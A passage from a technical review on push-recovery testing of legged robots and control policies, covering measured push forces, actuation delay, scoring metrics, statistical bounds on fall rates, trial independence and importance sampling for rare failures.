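where m is the impactor's mass and v its velocity. If the impactor stops dead, J equals its original momentum. If it bounces back at a fifth of its original speed, the robot receives 20 percent more. The researchers recorded the impactor's speed after contact, so future tests of this kind could report both figures.

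Kim and colleagues measured the force directly by pushing a real G1 through a load cell, a force sensor. They compared their controller with a version that lacked its "hold layer", which shifts the pressure under the feet to resist a push without stepping. Both versions had stepping switched off. They ran 12 series of sideways pushes on each version, increasing the force in each series until the robot failed to hold its position.

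The median of the largest push withstood in each series was 69 newtons with the hold layer and zero without it. Between 40 and 80 newtons, the robot withstood 42 of 49 pushes with the full controller and none of 6 with the reduced one. Neither controller is learned, but the experiment shows that researchers can run a controlled comparison on hardware if they measure every push and change only one part of the controller.

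A shared test method would make such results easier to compare. The standards organisation ASTM began a proposal, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots*, in June 2023 because no standard existed. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* still listed only this proposal and no active standards.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, used results from a test under the draft method. A swinging pendulum hit a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot running its manufacturer's controller. They looked at how far the robot had moved and turned once it was steady again, which provides more information from each costly trial than recording only whether the robot fell.

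### Delay, motors, contact and wear

A real robot responds later than an ideal simulated one, because its sensors, computer and motors all take time. Kim and colleagues calculated the cost of this delay for a robot that has to keep its feet in place. They treated the robot as an inverted pendulum. If the controller begins to respond after a delay L, the largest push it can hold is

F_max(L) = F_max(0) · e^{−ωL},

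where ω depends on the height of the robot's centre of mass and is about 3.8 per second for the G1. Each 10 milliseconds of delay therefore costs about 3.7 percent of the force, and 100 milliseconds costs about a third. Delays in sensing the push and in moving the motors add together. In simulation, the loss from short delays closely followed this formula.

Motor limits matter most just after a push, when the controller commands the most torque. A simple simulator may let a motor supply the same maximum torque at any speed and temperature. A real motor usually supplies less at high speed, and *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) notes that motors also behave differently as they heat up. A robot might therefore recover from a push at the start of a session and fall after the same push an hour later.

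The same review notes that real feet are usually soft, while most simulators treat them as rigid. This affects how quickly a foot grips after a recovery step. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compares simulated and real ground forces on one foot of a four-legged robot while a learned policy rocks the body. A similar comparison during a push would help show whether a simulated recovery relies on foot forces that the real robot can't produce.

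Researchers often vary the simulated robot's properties during training. Spoljaric and colleagues, for instance, used random delays of up to 15 milliseconds and changed motor strength by up to 10 percent. Testing in a second simulator is another easy check. Cha and colleagues trained their humanoid policies in one simulator and tested them in another that included motor and contact effects missing from the first. But two simulators can share an error, such as modeling the feet as too rigid.

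Wear and the risk of damage limit the number of hardware trials. Weng and colleagues put foam on Digit and attached the robot loosely to an overhead rail, so it never hit the floor and they had to judge falls from observation and recorded motion. In the study of humanoid recovery based on classical balance control, the real robot got up in all 10 attempts, but its joints sometimes oscillated rapidly afterwards, and the researchers intervened for safety. Counting only successful recoveries would have missed the oscillation, which the paper attributes to differences in damping between the simulator and the robot.

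Researchers have compared ordinary walking in simulation and on hardware since at least 2018, when *Sim-to-Real* showed that learned controllers for a four-legged robot did about as well on hardware as in simulation once training used a more accurate simulator and random variation. But none of the push studies above applies the same measured pushes to a learned policy in simulation and on the real robot, so they don't show how closely a push threshold measured in simulation matches the one on hardware.

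Kim and colleagues tested a controller that isn't learned, both in simulation and on a real G1. In simulation, the robot began to resist a push after 10 to 15 milliseconds. The real robot took a median of 69 milliseconds, measured from when the force passed 25 newtons. If their formula relating delay to the force the robot can withstand also applies to hardware, the longer delay would reduce that force by roughly a fifth. They tried to measure the effect of delay on the real robot but stopped the test because pushes by hand varied too much to reveal it.

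## What a count of recoveries can establish

Most push tests produce a count of recoveries or an average over runs. How much researchers can learn about a controller from that number depends first on what they chose to record.

### Four ways to score a push test

Researchers score push tests by death rate, cumulative cost, recovery time, or the largest push the machine survives. These measures can rank the same controllers differently.

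A fall that ends a CartPole episode early can lower its cumulative cost. Take the cost formula of Han and colleagues, ignore the cart's position, and suppose that after a push the pole's lean grows by 4 degrees per step until it reaches the limit of 20. Those five steps cost

20 × (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.8² + 1²) = 44.

Another policy catches the pole but lets it sway for the remaining 150 steps, with a root-mean-square lean of 5 degrees. Each step costs 20 × (5/20)² = 1.25 on average, or about 188 in total. By total cost, the policy that dropped the pole looks four times better. One remedy is to assign the maximum cost of 20 to every step missed after a fall. This adds about 2,900 to the cost of the fall and corrects the ranking. But falls would then dominate the average, and it would show little more than how often the machine falls.

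The death rate doesn't measure how close each run came to a fall. A pole that leans 3 degrees and one that leans 19 both count as recoveries. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which it took 80 trials to establish a difference between two robot policies when each trial was scored as success or failure, but only 18 with a graded score. A push test could get a graded score by recording the largest lean in each run.

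A single measure can also miss a failure. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested one policy on a simulated four-legged robot. The policy failed at its task in only 1.5 percent of runs but exceeded its safety limit in 99.8 percent. They count a run as a failure if either happens. A HalfCheetah test could likewise count a run as failed if the machine ends up on its back or has not regained its target speed by a deadline.

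Recovery time can be measured only in runs where the machine recovers, so average recovery time can favour a weak controller. Suppose half the pushes are easy and take 1 second to recover from, and half are hard and take 3 seconds. A controller that recovers from all of them averages 2 seconds. One that falls after every hard push averages 1 second, so it looks twice as fast.

The largest push a controller survives depends on how researchers search for it. In *Configuration Path Control*, Pankov (2022) hit a simulated two-legged walker with random blows of steadily increasing strength until it fell, and averaged 100 trials per controller. If the strength rose half as fast, the walker would receive twice as many blows at each level and would tend to fall at a lower level. A threshold based on a success rate, such as the J₈₀ of the humanoid tests, avoids this problem if every push comes in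 a separate run.

### Why average return is a poor guide

Pankov calls the mean return a "poor indicator" of stability because it contains no information about states outside those the policy met in training. The experiment supports this. Ten walkers had similar returns, energy use and similar-looking gaits, but differed widely in how much disturbance they could withstand. A correction applied after training, using only recorded training data, roughly doubled the strength of the blows they could withstand.

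Including pushes in the episodes would make the return more informative, but an average still hides how the results are spread. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, give the example of a robot cook that makes an excellent breakfast 85 percent of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. It can have the same average return as one that makes a decent breakfast every day. They propose scoring a policy by

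average return − α × MAD,

where α sets how much consistency matters. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the returns from their own median.

This works badly for falls. Suppose a policy earns 100 in 95 runs and 0 in the five runs in which it falls. The median is 100 and most runs score exactly that, so the MAD is zero, as it would be if the policy never fell, and raising α makes no difference. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because a few unusual runs barely affect it, but in a push test the unusual runs are often the falls.

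### How many trials

If a policy's true death rate is p, the chance that it survives n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the death rate after n trials without a fall:

p = 1 − 0.05^{1/n}, or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a fall | Upper bound on the death rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
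| about 30,000 | 0.01% |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the counts for 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. The bound of 3 percent means that a policy that truly falls in 3 percent of trials would get through 100 trials without a fall only about one time in 20. This method cannot practically establish very low rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that establishing a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

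Each fall raises the number of trials needed. GS and colleagues calculate that showing with 90 percent confidence that a policy fails less than 5 percent of the time takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 306 if ten do. They suggest adding trials only while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort, but their bound assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose an evaluator runs 45 trials and adds another 32 if exactly one fails. A policy with a true failure rate of 5 percent then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from about 10 percent to about 14.5 percent. Sequential tests account for such repeated checks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one that reduced the number of robot trials by up to 32 percent.

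Claiming that the policy passes at every push size tested also requires more trials at each size. GS and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among their test conditions, so with nine conditions, each one requires 88 trials without a failure instead of 45.

Comparing two controllers can take even more trials. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, a success rate near one half can be measured to within about 30 percentage points with ten trials and about 10 points with 100. *Physical AI* estimates that reliably distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 percent takes about 356 trials per policy. Han and colleagues used 100 trials at each magnitude in 2020, so a ten-point gap at one magnitude would be weak evidence of a difference between controllers, while a fifty-point gap would be strong evidence.

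Simulators allow a more efficient comparison, because both controllers can be tested with the same 100 starting states and pushes. Runs in which both recover or both fall don't help to decide which is better. If the outcomes differ in only ten runs, and the same controller recovers in all ten, the recovery rates differ by only ten percentage points, but two equally good controllers would split those ten runs so unevenly only about once in 500 comparisons.

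### When trials are not independent

These calculations assume independent trials, but a simulator can repeat the same trial without anyone noticing. Glossop and colleagues note that many simulators are fully deterministic. If the starting state and push are always the same and the policy makes no random draws, 500 recoveries count as one trial, and the formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate. The test shows that the policy recovers in that one case, but provides almost no information about how often it would fail in others.

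GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for each episode to make their runs independent, but independent runs can still be very similar. In the 2019 CartPole test, the starting position varied widely, but the push came 100 steps later. A good controller removes most of the differences in that time, so many of the pushes hit a cart-pole in almost the same state. The count is valid for a cart-pole that has mostly settled, but it is weak evidence about one that is moving fast.

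*Physical AI* warns that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can make the results of hardware trials depend on each other. Suppose a team pushes a robot ten times in each of ten sessions, and the outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the motors run hot on some days. The 100 pushes then estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as 18 independent pushes would, since 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18.

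### One policy or an algorithm

Suppose researchers train ten policies with one algorithm, test each in 500 episodes, and find that the policies fall in 10 percent of episodes on average. The average would be the same whether every policy fell in 10 percent of its episodes or nine never fell and one always did, since either group would fall 500 times in 5,000 episodes.

An engineer would much rather have the mixed group, because they would be able to identify the bad policy with a few test pushes and keep nine excellent ones. Choosing among the policies in the uniform group gains nothing.

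The two groups also differ in how well they predict the next training run. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates variation between training runs from the randomness of evaluation. Adapted to a push test with R training runs and E episodes per policy, the variance of the average death rate is

σ_run²/R + σ_episode²/(RE),

where σ_run² is the variance of the true death rate between policies and σ_episode² is the average variance of outcomes within a policy. In the uniform group, the first term is zero and the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. In the mixed group, the second term is zero and the standard error is about 9.5 points. Treating all 5,000 episodes as independent would give 0.4 points for both. Only more training runs can reduce the 9.5.

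If one of ten training runs produces a bad policy, the 95 percent interval for the chance that the next run does too is 0.3 to 45 percent. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the interval for a new run's chance of success extends down to 92.9 percent even when all 50 runs succeed.

The 2019 results of Han and colleagues include a band showing the standard deviation between policies. Such a band would clearly separate the two groups, because the standard deviation would be about 1 point in the uniform group and 30 in the mixed one. A list of the ten death rates would be even clearer, but reducing each policy to a pass or a fail would lose information. In the grid-world task that Reveron-Fonseca studied, about ten pairs of training runs were enough to detect a ten-point gap in success. Detecting it from only a yes-or-no verdict on whether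 each run had learned the task would have taken about a hundred pairs.

Many studies use too few training runs to support claims about algorithms. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, found that 38 of 66 papers did not discuss multiple runs. It recommends at least five and encourages 20 or more. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each baseline 20 times on eight tasks. The uncertainty in the final score fell from about 90 percent of the average with two runs to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower uncertainty interval than 20 did, because the first three happened to score similarly.

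A claim about one policy does not need multiple training runs. GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm and tested it in 10,000 episodes under each condition. This is enough for their purpose of helping a buyer decide whether to accept a particular policy from a supplier, but it can't show which algorithm is better. The LAC comparison left out SAC policies that had failed in training, so its claim falls between one about a particular policy and one about an algorithm.

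### Estimating rare falls

Importance sampling can estimate a low rate of falls with far fewer runs. It makes dangerous disturbances more common in the test, then corrects for this. If a sequence of pushes is 100 times as likely in the test as in real use, each fall it causes counts as a hundredth of a fall.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) estimates how often a simulated pendulum with a rule-based controller falls under random torques. The pendulum fell in about 2 runs in 100,000. The chance of seeing no fall in 50,000 ordinary runs is about 38 percent, and estimates from that many runs were off by 81 percent on average. The paper's method, which learns which torques are dangerous in each state, was off by 6 percent with the same number of runs.

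An older importance-sampling method found falls to only one side. When Delecki and colleagues repeated the experiment, its estimates were nearly the same each time but about half the true value. Close agreement between repetitions is therefore not enough to show that such an estimate is right.

A single push amounts to a new starting state, so methods for finding dangerous starting states also apply to push tests. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) studied a car braking behind another. The starting states that led to a crash lay in a small region near the edge of the set a simpler model marked as safe. Sampling that region more heavily brought their upper bound on the failure rate close to the true value, about 0.85 percent, much faster than ordinary sampling did.

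Importance sampling tightened the bound only slightly on a simulated drone with 12 state variables. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38 percent with importance sampling and 1.43 percent without it, compared with a true rate of about 1.37 percent. Dietrich and colleagues note that their map of the dangerous region missed some of the failures, which reduces the benefit.

Proof can also reduce the number of trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses symbolic reasoning to rule out failure for most inputs to a program and samples only the rest. A verified region of attraction could do the same for a controller. If it covered 99 percent of the states in which pushes leave the machine, a fall rate of at most 1 in 100 from the unverified states would mean at most 1 in 10,000 overall. Showing this would take 299 trials from the unverified states without a fall, instead of 30,000 from all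 states.

### From the test to ordinary use

Suppose a policy has survived 30,000 independent pushes in simulation without a fall. To conclude that it will be reliable in use, an engineer needs four more premises:

1. The test pushes represent the disturbances that the machine will meet.
2. The simulator responds to a push as the real machine would.
3. The recorded outcome covers everything that matters to the user.
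4. Nobody tuned or selected the policy using this test.

Test pushes are representative only if they match real operation in frequency as well as size. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be as probable in testing as in real operation. A fall rate at 100 newtons doesn't measure how often such a push occurs. Suppose that in every 1,000 hours a machine meets one 100-newton push, which has a 10 percent chance of making it fall, and fifty 80-newton pushes, which each have a 1 percent chance. The weaker pushes then cause five times as many falls.

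The machine will also encounter disturbances other than pushes. One policy that GS and colleagues tested in a navigation task failed in 2.9 percent of undisturbed runs. Noise in its commands barely changed the failure rate, but moderate random noise in its sensors raised it to 25 percent.

Running more trials does not correct a simulator's errors. If the real motors respond later than the simulated ones, another 30,000 runs will make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong. Only a comparison with hardware can reveal the error, and hardware tests usually have few trials. Twenty-nine pushes without a fall on a real robot can only support an upper bound of 10 percent on the probability of a fall.

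The outcome measure can be too narrow even when the count is accurate. Neither CartPole's death rate nor its cost accounts for force, so a policy could score well while switching the motor between full left and full right at every step. On a real machine, this could quickly wear out the motor.

Tuning a controller on the same test used to report its robustness makes the result look better than it is. If researchers try 20 settings that all have a true death rate of 10 percent, and test each in 100 episodes, the best will typically show about 5 percent by luck. Retesting that setting in new episodes would correct the figure, but researchers would need a different kind of push to find out whether the setting suits only one-step pushes.

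Doubts about the premises add up, so an engineer who is 90 percent sure of each of the four may be only 60 percent sure that all of them hold, no matter how many pushes the policy has recovered from.

Defenders of push tests can argue that the tests are useful even though they don't prove reliability. Simulated push tests take few resources, and a single fall that another controller could have avoided is enough to expose a weakness. A common test also lets researchers compare designs from different laboratories, which is impossible when each laboratory chooses its own force, duration and timing.

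This is a good reason to keep running push tests, and ranking designs requires less than proving that one is reliable. The ranking may still be right if the simulator makes every controller look somewhat too good, but the simulator's errors may favour one design over another. A controller that reacts to small errors with full force may win when the simulated motors respond instantly but lose when they respond late. The ranking can also depend on the disturbance, as it did for SAC and LQR. Once a shared test becomes popular, researchers have a reason to tune for it, so its organisers would need to keep some pushes secret or change them regularly.
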